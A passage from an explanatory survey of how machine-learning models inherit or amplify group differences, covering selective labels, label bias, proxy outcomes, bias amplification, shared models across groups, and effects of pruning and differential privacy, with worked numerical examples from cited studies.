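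The equation only helps where there are cases to learn from. Suppose the manager hires people from A who score at least 60 on a test but requires 80 from B. Nobody knows how members of B who scored between 60 and 79 would have performed. A model can still make predictions about them, but it has to extend a pattern from A or from B's higher scorers, so its inductive bias determines its predictions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results about what algorithms can achieve, but only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the record and that every kind of applicant has some chance of selection. If the decision-maker sees more than the records contain, the paper offers only partial answers.

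### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth also tested their results on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They limited the data to Black people and non-Hispanic White people, and to stops that led to a search, because the records show whether a person carried contraband only if an officer searched them. They treated age, sex, build, time and place as the recorded features. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, stood in for information that only the officer had.

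They then simulated officers with different degrees of prejudice. They used part of the data to estimate how likely each person was to be carrying contraband, based on the stated reasons as well as the recorded features. In the rest, they treated people whose estimated chance fell below a cutoff as unsearched, and varied how much lower the cutoff was for Black people. They always kept half of the searches, but Black people's share of these ranged from 80% to 95%. They then trained new models without the stated reasons and counted how many Black people fell into the top half of predicted risk.

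The results matched the theory. As the simulated officers became more prejudiced, the number of Black people in the top half fell when the model predicted contraband among those searched. It rose when the model predicted who would be searched, or when it counted everyone the officers had not searched as carrying no contraband.

This is good evidence that the theorems still apply with ordinary software, limited data and realistic records. But Rambachan and Roth wrote the search rule themselves, so the result isn't evidence that New York's officers behaved like the simulated ones. Their data also covered only people whom real officers had already chosen to search.

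### Which model earns more

Bias reversal can be expensive for an employer. Suppose a good hire earns the company 5 and a bad one costs it 10, so it breaks even on someone with a 67% chance of success. In the example, the model of success among hires gives B a score of 0.8. If the company trusts this score, it hires everyone from B and loses an average of 1 per person, because only 60% succeed. The model of the manager's decisions gives B a score of 0.5, so the company hires nobody from B and loses nothing.

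*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) analyzes a firm that inherits a data set from a prejudiced decision-maker and uses it to screen applicants from the disadvantaged group. The firm can use a model that predicts success among past hires or one that predicts past decisions. Jin assumed that hiring all of these applicants would lose money and that better records indicate better candidates. Under these and some more technical conditions, the two models are equally profitable at exactly one level of past prejudice. The firm earns more by predicting success when past prejudice is below that level, and by predicting past decisions when it is above.

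The reason is that the two models fail differently at the extremes. When past prejudice was very strong, only exceptional people from the group were hired, so a model trained on their success gives almost everyone a high score and the firm hires too many. A model trained on past decisions gives almost everyone a low score, and a firm that hires nobody at least breaks even. In Jin's simulations, which used several common distributions for the applicants' records, the two profit curves crossed only once.

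Jin's model is a weak argument for copying prejudiced decisions. Both scores rise with the strength of an applicant's record, so they rank the group's applicants in the same order and differ only in how many they pass. Profits differ because the firm uses a distorted score without correcting for the distortion. It could do equally well with either score if it found the right cutoff, for instance by hiring a few people on trial and seeing how they did.

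### Prejudice in what gets recorded

Rambachan and Roth assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study what happens when the outcomes recorded for one group are wrong. They start with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which divides applicants into promising and unpromising ones. Even this classifier is wrong about a share *n* of the applicants in each category, so a share 1 − *n* of the promising applicants would succeed, as would a share *n* of the unpromising ones.

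Now suppose that a prejudiced reviewer records a share *v* of B's successes as failures. The reviewer never turns a failure into a success, and A's records are all correct. Among B's promising applicants, the share with a recorded success falls to (1 − *n*)(1 − *v*). A yes-or-no rule that minimises errors on these records still accepts them as long as

(1 − *n*)(1 − *v*) > 1/2.

Beyond that point it rejects everyone in B.

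Suppose B has 100 promising and 100 unpromising applicants and *n* is 0.1, so that 90 of the promising ones would succeed. If the reviewer mislabels 40% of the successes, the records for the promising applicants contain 54 successes and 46 failures. The best rule on these records is still to accept all 100, which is what the company would have learned from correct records. If the reviewer mislabels 50%, the records contain 45 successes and 55 failures, and the best rule is to reject all 100. The prejudice has no effect on decisions until *v* passes about 0.44, and then the company rejects every applicant from B.

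This sudden change depends on the model being able to treat the groups separately. Blum and Stangl assume that the signs of a promising applicant may differ between A and B. If the signs were the same, the company could learn them from A's records alone and apply them to everyone.

Records can also go missing. Blum and Stangl suggest that successful people from B might be under-represented in the data for cultural reasons or because they had other options. Let *β* be the share of B's successes that remain, and suppose all the failures remain. Successes then still outnumber failures among the promising applicants as long as

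(1 − *n*)*β* > *n*.

With *n* = 0.1, this holds until *β* falls to 0.11, so 89% of B's successes could disappear without changing the rule. Mislabelling does more damage because each wrong label removes a success and adds a failure. More noise makes both problems worse, as the tipping points below show.

| Noise *n* | Share of B's successes mislabelled | Share of B's successes missing |
|---|---|---|
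| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 57% |

Missing records hurt B in Blum and Stangl's model but helped it in Rambachan and Roth's, because Blum and Stangl's process removes the group's successes from the data, while a manager who hires only the best of B keeps out its likely failures. Knowing that B is under-represented is therefore not enough to predict whether a trained model will underrate or overrate it.

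The two kinds of error can also hide each other. Suppose there is no noise and that 100 of 400 people in B would succeed. The company loses the records of 200 of the 300 failures and mislabels half of the successes. Of the 200 remaining records, 50 show a success, so B's recorded success rate is still the correct 25%, and checking it would not reveal the problem. But the promising applicants now have 50 recorded successes and 50 false failures, so accepting them fits the records no better than rejecting them. Blum and Stangl proved that adding a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the correct rule.

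### Why scores shift sooner than decisions

Prejudice in the data can leave a model's yes-or-no decisions unchanged, but it usually changes the model's scores. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) worked out how each kind of error changes the probability that a perfectly trained model would give. With wrong labels, the new probability is a linear function of the true one. If the reviewer mislabels a fraction *v* of successes and no failures, the new probability is (1 − *v*) times the true one. Missing records multiply the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant.

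If 20% of B's successes are mislabelled as failures, a promising applicant's score falls from 90% to 72%. If 20% are missing from the data instead, the odds of success fall from 9:1 to 7.2:1, and the score falls only to 88%. Both scores are above 50%, so a company that accepts everyone more likely than not to succeed would make the same decisions as before. A company with a 75% cutoff would reject B's promising applicants in the first case and accept them in the second.

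Ranking is the most sensitive to prejudice. Suppose A also has 100 promising applicants and the company gives its 100 places to the people with the highest scores. Even if the reviewer mislabels only 1% of B's successes, B's promising applicants score 89.1% and A's score 90%, so every place goes to A. The effect is this large because the applicants would otherwise be tied. Real applicants' scores vary more, which would make the change more gradual.

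Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derived how much of a prejudice in labels reaches a score when the model does not receive group membership directly. They measure it with a correspondence audit, a test that compares matched applications differing only in signals of group membership. If the error in the labels depends only on the group, then

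inherited gap = gap in the labels × change in the apparent probability of belonging to the group.

The last term measures how well the model's features reveal the group. The model reproduces none of this gap if the features reveal nothing about the group, and all of it if they reveal the group perfectly.

Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as correct, then added prejudice by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. They trained models on the altered scores, using lists of numbers that a language model produced from the application documents. They did not include gender as an input, but swapping names, pronouns and similar cues still changed the estimated probability that an applicant was male by 0.91.

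The models therefore reproduced about nine tenths of the gap deliberately added to the labels. At the highest setting, men had a five-point advantage in the labels, and the formula implies that about 4.6 points of it reached the scores. When the researchers simulated admitting the top 20%, the share of women among those admitted fell to almost zero.

A model trained on the unaltered scores rated the same application about 0.6 points lower when it appeared to come from a man, though the estimate was imprecise. This was surprising because Isley and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's scores after accounting for the qualities that admissions officers look for. They suggest that the numbers representing the documents captured some of those qualities poorly, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute.

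Isley and colleagues apply this idea to a hiring tool at Amazon that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Missing information about the applicants could have produced this penalty, as could prejudice in the company's past hiring, which is the usual explanation. They don't show that missing information was the cause, and we can't tell from the penalty alone which explanation is right.

### Why more features can make predictions worse

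Developers often give a model every feature they have, assuming it can ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that this can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is a proxy for it. Their main example is a model that predicts new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes.

Suppose two people have each been arrested three times, and that police make an arrest for one offence in ten in the first person's neighbourhood and one in five in the second's. The first person has probably committed about 30 offences and the second about 15. Suppose also that the average is 20 in both neighbourhoods and that people tend to move halfway towards the average over time. We would then expect the first person to commit another 25 offences and the second another 17.5, but we would expect 2.5 arrests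 for the first and 3.5 for the second.

A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will predict those arrests correctly but rank the wrong person as the greater risk. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will give both people the same score. This second model predicts arrests less accurately but crime more accurately, because it does not treat heavy policing as a sign of future offending.

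Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a rule for cases like this. Leaving out the new feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other features, it goes with a higher recorded label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. Their proof covers models in which the feature has a linear effect. If the errors in the label are random and unrelated to any feature, the usual advice to include more information is correct.

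Adding information to a model can make its predictions of behaviour worse than predicting the average for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe arrests and behaviour with linear equations in which every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so predicting the average gives an average squared error of 1. We can solve these equations for a case in which the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and the other links in the model have a strength of 0.4. Adding the neighbourhood then reduces the error for future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but increases the error for future behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14.

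A developer can check how a feature relates to arrests but usually not how it relates to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore tested different assumptions about that relationship, using 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those features plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They then simulated the true offences. The smaller model was better when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and the larger one was better when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. Real arrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

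A second test used data on a health-risk algorithm trained on medical spending, and these data included a measure of the true outcome. They were synthetic, to protect patients' privacy, but statistically similar to the original data. A model without past spending and demographic features identified more patients who later had serious health needs than a model with those features, regardless of how many places the care programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

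Isley and colleagues saw the same pattern in their admissions data. They replaced the language model's numbers with 396 measures that the admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience. Models with only these measures were worse at predicting the altered scores than models that also had the language model's numbers, but better at predicting the original ones. This pattern depends on the prejudice being attached to gender itself. When the researchers instead rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, which are held mostly by men, the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew. Degree subject was one of the relevant measures, so restricting the models to those measures could not keep the distortion out.

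### What the models leave out

Each of these models isolates one route from prejudice to output, but an employer can easily be prejudiced in both hiring and reviews. In the example with identical records, the people hired from B succeed 80% of the time. If the same manager later gives a quarter of the successful ones a bad review, their recorded success rate falls to 60%, which is the true rate for all of B's applicants, so the two acts of prejudice cancel out. With more bad reviews the model underrates B, and with fewer it overrates B. Rambachan and Roth's result is therefore most useful where the outcome is hard to falsify. Officers could falsify even contraband finds by planting evidence or ignoring it.

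Blum and Stangl's sharp tipping point also depends on the strong assumptions that both groups have the same success rate and the same amount of noise, and that every success in B is equally likely to be mislabelled. A reviewer who mainly underrates people with foreign degrees could push those people past the tipping point while leaving the rest of B unaffected.

All the main theorems also describe models trained on unlimited data, but prejudice often leaves little data about the group it affects. If the manager had hired only ten strong candidates from B, their recorded success rate would typically differ from 80% by about 13 points. The theorems don't cover every form of discrimination either. Rambachan and Roth note that the conclusions may differ if discrimination comes from stereotypes or from estimates that are less precise for one group.

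Data can sometimes rule out an explanation. Favier and colleagues invented a data set in which no one with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label. Among people with master's degrees, 75% of men and 50% of women have a positive label, and among those with doctorates, all of the men and two thirds of the women do. In total, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have positive labels.

Suppose someone claims that men and women have the same true success rate and that wrong labels explain the whole gap. If mislabelling is equally common for everyone of the same sex, the men's labels must be correct, because any errors would have shown up among those with bachelor's degrees or doctorates. The men's true rate is then 71%. At least two thirds of the women's successes must be labelled correctly, so the women's true rate is at most 41%, and the claim is false under these assumptions. But the data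 fit a different claim, that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to succeed and that a third of the women's successes have the wrong label. Favier and colleagues found that even when a claim fits, several patterns of mislabelling can be consistent with the same data, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge.

The models also cover only one round. In Rambachan and Roth's model, people don't change their behaviour in response to the police, and Jin's has a single firm with no competitors. Over several rounds, one kind of error might last longer than the other. A company that trusts a score of 0.8 for B will hire from the group, see that only 60% succeed, and be able to correct the score. A company that rejects B because past managers did doesn't get this evidence.

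## Mathematical models of how learning algorithms create group differences

A model trained on a company's data can produce a larger difference between groups than the data contain, even if the labels are all correct, the records cover everyone who applied, and none of the managers is prejudiced. This is one form of *bias amplification*. It can result from information that only weakly predicts the label, from too little data, or from using one model for two different groups, and the remedy depends on the cause.

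### Why the best classifier can exaggerate a difference

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 750 in group A and 250 in group B would perform well. The company knows only each applicant's group and test score. In both groups, the scores of good and poor performers form two bell curves whose centres are half a standard deviation apart. The test is weak, since the best rule based on it alone would classify only about 60% of all applicants correctly.

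To make as few mistakes as possible, the company should accept anyone who is more likely than not to perform well. Before the test, the odds that someone from A will perform well are 3 to 1. A low score reduces those odds, but the test is so weak that the company should reject only people from A who score more than about 2.2 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two centres. In B the odds start at 1 to 3, so an applicant must score at least about 2.2 standard deviations above the midpoint to get in. The best rule accepts 988 people from A and 12 from B, a difference of 98 percentage points in acceptance between groups that differ by 50 points in performance.

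Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for this effect. They studied outcomes rather than social groups, but we can apply the formula to each group separately. Let *p* be the group's base rate and *D* the distance between the centres in standard deviations. Then the share accepted exceeds the base rate by

1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)·Φ(*β* + *D*/2) − *p*·Φ(*β* − *D*/2), where *β* = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D*.

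Here *β* is the cutoff, measured from the midpoint, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *x* standard deviations from its centre. For group A, *β* is −2.2, and the cutoff excludes 2.6% of the poor performers and 0.7% of the good ones. The formula gives 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.026 − 0.75 × 0.007, or about 0.24, so the company accepts 99% of A instead of 75%. The same calculation for B gives about −0.24, so the company accepts 1% instead of 25%.

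The table shows the effect of better tests. Its last column gives the accuracy of a rule that accepts the highest scorers in each group until the share accepted equals the base rate.

| Separation *D* | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Accuracy of the best rule | Accuracy when acceptance matches base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 75% | 69% |
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 78% | 75% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 87% | 87% |
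| 3 | 76% | 24% | 94% | 94% |

With the weak test, removing the amplification lowers accuracy by six points. To accept 750 people from A instead of 988, the company must reject 238 people who are each more likely than not to perform well, and about 150 of them would have. No algorithm can avoid this loss with the same test, because the original rule already made the fewest errors possible. A better test reduces both the amplification and the accuracy lost by removing it.

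Accuracy is a poor guide to what the rule does to people, though. The best rule is correct for about 75% of each group, but it turns down 244 of the 250 people in B who would have performed well and accepts 244 of the 250 in A who wouldn't. Accepting everyone from A and nobody from B, without giving the test, would be almost exactly as accurate. A company could reasonably decide that the extra mistakes are worth making.

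The amplification appears only when the company turns scores into yes-or-no decisions. The scores are calibrated and average 75% in A and 25% in B. A lender that used such scores to set interest rates, instead of refusing loans, would work with the original 50-point difference.

Hiding group membership gives a very different result. In this example, test scores are related to group only through performance, so the best rule without the group column accepts everyone who scores above the midpoint. It accepts 55% of A and 45% of B, a much smaller difference than the true one, but it is right only 60% of the time.

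Leino and colleagues checked the formula on four public datasets that roughly fit its assumptions. In one about drug use, 78% of people belonged to the larger class, and a standard classifier assigned about 90% of people to it. The formula gives about 94%. In a breast cancer dataset, where the features separated the classes better, the classifier overpredicted the larger class by only two percentage points.

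### Too much weight on weak features

The formula gives no amplification when exactly half of the cases are positive, but Leino and colleagues produced some by training a model on balanced artificial data. The data had one strong feature pointing towards each class and 1,000 weak features all pointing towards the positive class. The trained model predicted the positive class about 74% of the time.

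They traced this to an inductive bias of *gradient descent*, the usual method of training. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to each feature's weight to reduce the mismatch between the model's predictions and the labels. With few examples, it tends to give weak features too much weight. One such feature has little effect, but when hundreds favor the positive class, ordinary variation in them causes the model to classify many negative cases as positive.

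Job applications may contain many weak clues of this kind, such as hobbies, student societies and turns of phrase. If those that point towards success are more common on group A's CVs, overweighting them would favour A even if the two groups performed equally well.

This amplification is an error that the best classifier would not make, so removing it need not reduce accuracy. Leino and colleagues kept the features with the most influence in each direction and set the weights of the others to zero. They chose how many to keep by minimizing amplification without losing accuracy on the training data. On the *prostate* dataset, the excess fell from 47 points to 10, while accuracy rose from little better than chance to 90%. The method was less useful on some other datasets. On *colon*, it reduced a 23-point excess by only half a point.

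A developer can get some idea of which problem they have by training on larger and larger samples. Amplification from overweighted features shrinks as the data grow, while amplification from weak information remains even with unlimited data.

### One model for two groups

When two groups share a model instead of each having its own rule, the larger group usually has more influence on it. A simple example is the *k*-means method, which summarizes data by placing centres. Suppose it has to use a single centre to summarize 90 people from group A, all at position 0 on some scale, and 10 people from group B, all at position 10. The method minimizes the average squared distance to the centre, so it puts the centre at the overall mean, 1. The squared distance is then 1 for each person in A and 81 for each person in B.

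Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, measured this effect in real data. In American census records, the average squared distance was up to 15% larger for women than for men, and up to four times as large for Asian and Pacific Islander people as for White people. In a set of credit records, it was up to 12% larger for people with less education.

Their alternative, like the second plan for the two clinics on a road, minimizes the larger of the groups' averages. In their data, though, equalizing or nearly equalizing the averages raised the overall average only slightly, by at most 4.1% when they compared two groups at a time. Earlier fair clustering methods tried to mix the groups in equal proportions within each cluster, but the one Ghadiri and colleagues tested left the averages unequal.

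The same thing can happen when a model makes predictions. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) considers software that marks essays by pupils who are still learning English and by a much larger number of other pupils. The software's boundary between high-scoring essays and the rest depends mostly on the larger group, so it can miss good essays by English learners. The effect on each group follows from

predicted rate = true rate + false positives − false negatives,

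where each term is a share of the whole group. Suppose 20% of the learners' essays deserve a high score, and the software misses 8 points' worth of them and wrongly promotes 2 points' worth. Its predicted rate is then 14%. If the errors cancel out for the other pupils, leaving them at their true rate of 30%, the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 16. Every mark in the training data could be correct.

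### How long the smaller group has to wait

Training a model for longer can help the minority group. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split a model's total error into parts from the majority and the minority. They called a model that fits only the majority "stereotypical" and one that fits all the data "representative". In the example with one centre, the stereotypical model is at position 0 and the representative model is at position 1.

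When the minority contributes little to the total error, every representative model provably has a stereotypical one close by. The two are closest when the minority is small and varies little compared with the majority. From almost any starting point, a step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error. The exceptions lie in small regions around the stereotypical models. Training can therefore go almost all the way to a stereotypical model before it starts to fit the minority. Progress from there is slow because the gradient of the remaining error is small. In a one-number example with a typical step size, covering 99% of the remaining distance takes about 450 steps.

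Bachoc and colleagues then measured the delay in neural networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They removed all but 1% of the pictures from one class and trained a ResNet-18 network. Its accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data. Reaching 90% accuracy on the small class took almost four times as long as reaching 90% overall. With 30% of the pictures left, it took about twice as long, and with 80% left there was no delay. The delay was shorter for larger networks. With 1% left, the extra training time was 450% for a network with about half a million parameters and 145% for one with 42 million.

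In census data, the delay for women with high incomes, who made up 3% of the training set, was over 400%. This figure is hard to interpret because income, the label, partly defines the group. The network had to learn about a rare outcome as well as about women, and the experiment does not separate the two. The accuracies were also measured on the training data, so they don't measure how well the networks would do on new people.

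The final model is not very representative either. In the example with one centre, the centre ends at 1, which is still nine units from everyone in B. More training helps a group only when the model is flexible enough to fit both groups at once.

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved the equations for a linear model that learns from two groups with different rules, and found that the group it favours can change during training. When the groups had the same centre, the model initially learned faster about the group whose features varied more. By the end, the better-fitted group was the one with the larger product of population share and standard deviation. A group with a fifth of the data and three times the standard deviation could therefore start ahead and end up behind, since 0.2 × 3 is less than 0.8 × 1. A developer who compares the groups only once during training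 could misjudge which one the model will favour at the end.

### Comparing joint and separate training

If a shared model does worse for group B, the reason may simply be that B is harder to predict. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, deal with this by training separate models as well. Their measure is

amplification = gap in error with one shared model / gap in error with separate models.

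A value above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap. The ratio was derived for *ridge regression*, a linear method that penalizes large weights, when there are many features and examples. The groups can differ in how their features vary, how the features relate to the outcome and how much random error their labels contain. The ratio can exceed 1 even when both groups are the same size and no feature is misleading.

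The ratio has a simple formula in the limiting case where the groups are equally large, there is no penalty on the weights, and B's features vary much more than A's. It is *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the variance of the random error in B's labels divided by that in A's. For example, if *c* is 1.5, A's error variance is 1, and there are five examples for every feature, the equations give the following average squared errors.

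| | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| One shared model | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap has tripled, although neither group is worse off. B's varied data determine the weights precisely enough to remove A's error, while A's data barely reduce B's. A high ratio can therefore mean that sharing a model harmed one group or that it helped the other, and we need each group's error under both the shared and separate models to tell which. The ratio also becomes infinite when separate models would have equal errors for the two groups, however small the shared model's gap is.

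Training one model on both groups can also narrow the performance gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits randomly coloured red or green, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour did much worse on green digits than on red ones. A network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because the more accurately labelled red examples also helped it recognise green digits.

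### Model size, regularization and training time

In Subramonian and colleagues' theory, the effect of model size on the gap between groups depends on whether there are more examples than features. When examples outnumber features, a larger shared model usually has a smaller gap, though the gap levels off above zero. When features outnumber examples, the gap is largest when the model has about as many parameters as there are examples, and the amplification persists in larger models.

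The theory also shows that a gap between groups can persist at any model size if some features vary only in the minority, because the majority's examples provide no information about how to weight those features.

*Regularization* is a penalty that keeps a model simple, and stopping training early has a similar effect. With a strong penalty or very short training, the amplification ratio stays near 1. As the penalty weakens or training continues, the ratio generally rises above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and falls below 1 in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and examples are close, the ratio can fall at first and then rise, so there may be a best time to stop training.

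Bachoc and colleagues seem to contradict this by recommending larger networks and longer training, but they measured how soon a network fits the minority's training examples, whereas Subramonian and colleagues measured errors on new cases. A large network can eventually memorize the few examples it has from a group and still do badly on that group's new members. Bachoc and colleagues acknowledge that large models can pick up misleading patterns. It is therefore sensible to choose the model's size and training time by checking each group's error on data kept out of training.

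### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide a way to diagnose a gap in error rates. They write each group's average error as

error = noise + bias + variance,

so the gap between the groups is the sum of the gaps in these three parts. Noise is the error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier would make. Bias is the error that arises when the typical trained model differs from that classifier, and variance is the effect of differences between models trained on different samples. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula adjusts the noise and variance terms, since random variation can sometimes correct a wrong answer.

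| Part that differs between groups | Likely reason | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features say less about one group | Measure new features |
| Bias | The model's form suits one group better | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | One group has too few examples or more varied ones | Collect more examples from that group |

Suppose each group's error rate is 15 percentage points plus 100/√*n* points, where *n* is its number of training examples. With 10,000 examples from group A and 400 from group B, the error rates are 16% and 20%. Another 1,200 examples from B would reduce its error rate to 17.5%. But if B's error rate could never fall below 19%, more examples of the same kind could not close the gap. Chen and colleagues fitted curves like these to real data to estimate how a larger sample would affect error rates.

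Chen and colleagues predicted whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000. Their model missed 45% of the high earners among women and 39% among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in this error by 40%, but they estimated from a fitted curve that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was largest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the available features may explain men's managerial pay better than women's, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

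When the researchers predicted how readers would rate books, their results suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap. They also used clinical notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients, 71% of whom were White. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4%, so having the most data did not guarantee the best predictions. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

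Chen and colleagues also proved that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalize the groups' errors without new information or some added bias or variance. A fairness constraint may then equalize errors by making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict. They argue that this is hard to defend in medicine, especially before anyone has tried collecting better data.

Their method has two limits. It treats the recorded labels as correct, so it cannot detect label bias. It also compares errors, which can hide a difference in decisions. In the example with the weak test, both groups have an error rate of 25%, so the overall gap is zero even though the company accepts 99% of A and 1% of B. An error gap appears among the people who would perform well, of whom the company rejects 1% in A and 97% in B. All of that gap is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, so more results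 from the old test won't help and the company needs a better one.

### Applying these results to deep networks

Most of these formulas describe linear models, but many modern systems are deep networks, which build their own features in many layers. The weak-test example carries over to deep networks most easily because it describes the best possible rule for the data. Any model that comes close to the fewest possible errors must make similar decisions, whatever its design.

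The argument about weak features is less certain. Leino and colleagues treated the last layer of a deep network as a linear model and applied the same fixes. In a network trained to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive", keeping only the influential features reduced the excess from 7.7 points to 0.2 and barely changed accuracy. But the numbers of features favouring each class were already almost equal, and balancing them exactly made no difference, so removing the weak features may have worked for a different reason than it did in the linear model.

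Subramonian and colleagues represent a network by a linear model with random connections. Such a model often cannot learn what even a single unit of an ordinary network computes. When they trained real networks on the coloured digits, the shared network's gap shrank and then levelled off as the network grew, as the theory predicted. The gap between separate networks did not shrink, and explaining this would require dropping one of their simplifying assumptions. Jain and colleagues also report that experiments with deeper networks on images supported their findings.

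Bachoc and colleagues' theorem covers deep networks, but it assumes that the error has curvature in every direction around the points where training can settle. Large networks often have directions in which the error barely changes. A small penalty on the weights restores some curvature, but the weaker the curvature, the smaller the minority's influence must be for the theorem to apply.

These theories are therefore better at identifying possible causes than at predicting the size of a gap in a particular network. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of how models change during training, argues more broadly that fairness researchers can measure a disparity after training but can't yet say which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want. Developers still have to try a change, retrain the model and measure the result.

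## Training experiments on whether models copy or enlarge patterns in data

Changing one thing and retraining is also how to test the common belief that models only reflect their training data. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that this belief is wrong and that developers' design choices also contribute to harm. Hooker adds that changing the model can be less work than fixing the data. To resample or reweight data, developers must know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem, and they need labels for those features and for everything that stands in for them.

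Hooker's examples of such choices include the length of training and the use of *differential privacy*, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Developers achieve it by capping each example's influence and adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that accuracy falls much more for underrepresented groups than for others. In one experiment, a network trained this way to classify faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for White ones.

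### Compressing a model

Developers often shrink a network to run on a phone. In *pruning*, they delete most of its connections and keep those with the largest weights. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested how pruning affects different groups. They trained networks to tell from photographs whether celebrities had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the connections reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the extra errors were spread unevenly across groups.

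| Error rate | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond people missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the top row, where the error rate rose by about half for men and by 6% for women. They conclude that compression preserves overall accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases. However, men started with a lower rate of these errors, so the gap between the sexes narrowed slightly. Among blond people, women's error rate rose more than men's, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The results for age are clearer. The error rate rose from 5.2% to 6.2% for young people and from 5.7% to 7.8% for older people, so the gap widened in both relative and absolute terms.

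The data were the same throughout, so pruning caused these changes. Hooker and colleagues also found a way to look for such problems without group labels. They trained 30 full and 30 pruned networks and picked out the photographs on which the two sets usually disagreed. Rare attributes were overrepresented in this small set, and even the full networks classified only about half of the photographs correctly. A developer could have people inspect them. In later experiments with the same collection of photographs, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used long training runs because they gave both higher accuracy and less bias.

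### Who does the cooking

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, compared a model's output with its training data. Their model named the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. The cook was a man in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in 16% of the model's answers for new photographs.

Across 212 activities, the sex that was already more common gained five percentage points on average. It gained in only 46% of the activities, so some large increases must have outweighed the rest. For example, men's share of the people serving fell from 40% to 12%. In a second test, with 66 kinds of object, the average gain was 3.6 points, and the more common sex gained for about two thirds of the objects.

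The model had learned which people and activities usually go together, and it could use these patterns when a photograph was hard to interpret. This was often the case, since it got the activity and the roles right only about 24% of the time. Hard photographs had an effect similar to that of the weak test in the earlier hiring example.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's answers to keep each activity's gender ratio close to the one in the training data. This reduced amplification by about 40% for activities and 48% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the cooks rose only to 20%. A full correction would only have returned it to the 33% in the training data, regardless of what had produced that figure.

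A fall from 33% to 16% can happen because the model labels male cooks as women, or because it labels them correctly as men but doesn't label the activity as cooking. Wang and Russakovsky's *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) introduced a measure that separates the effect of group on task from the effect of task on group. Its values are comparable only within one direction and one dataset, so we can't use them to judge which effect is stronger.

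### Planting a link between group and label

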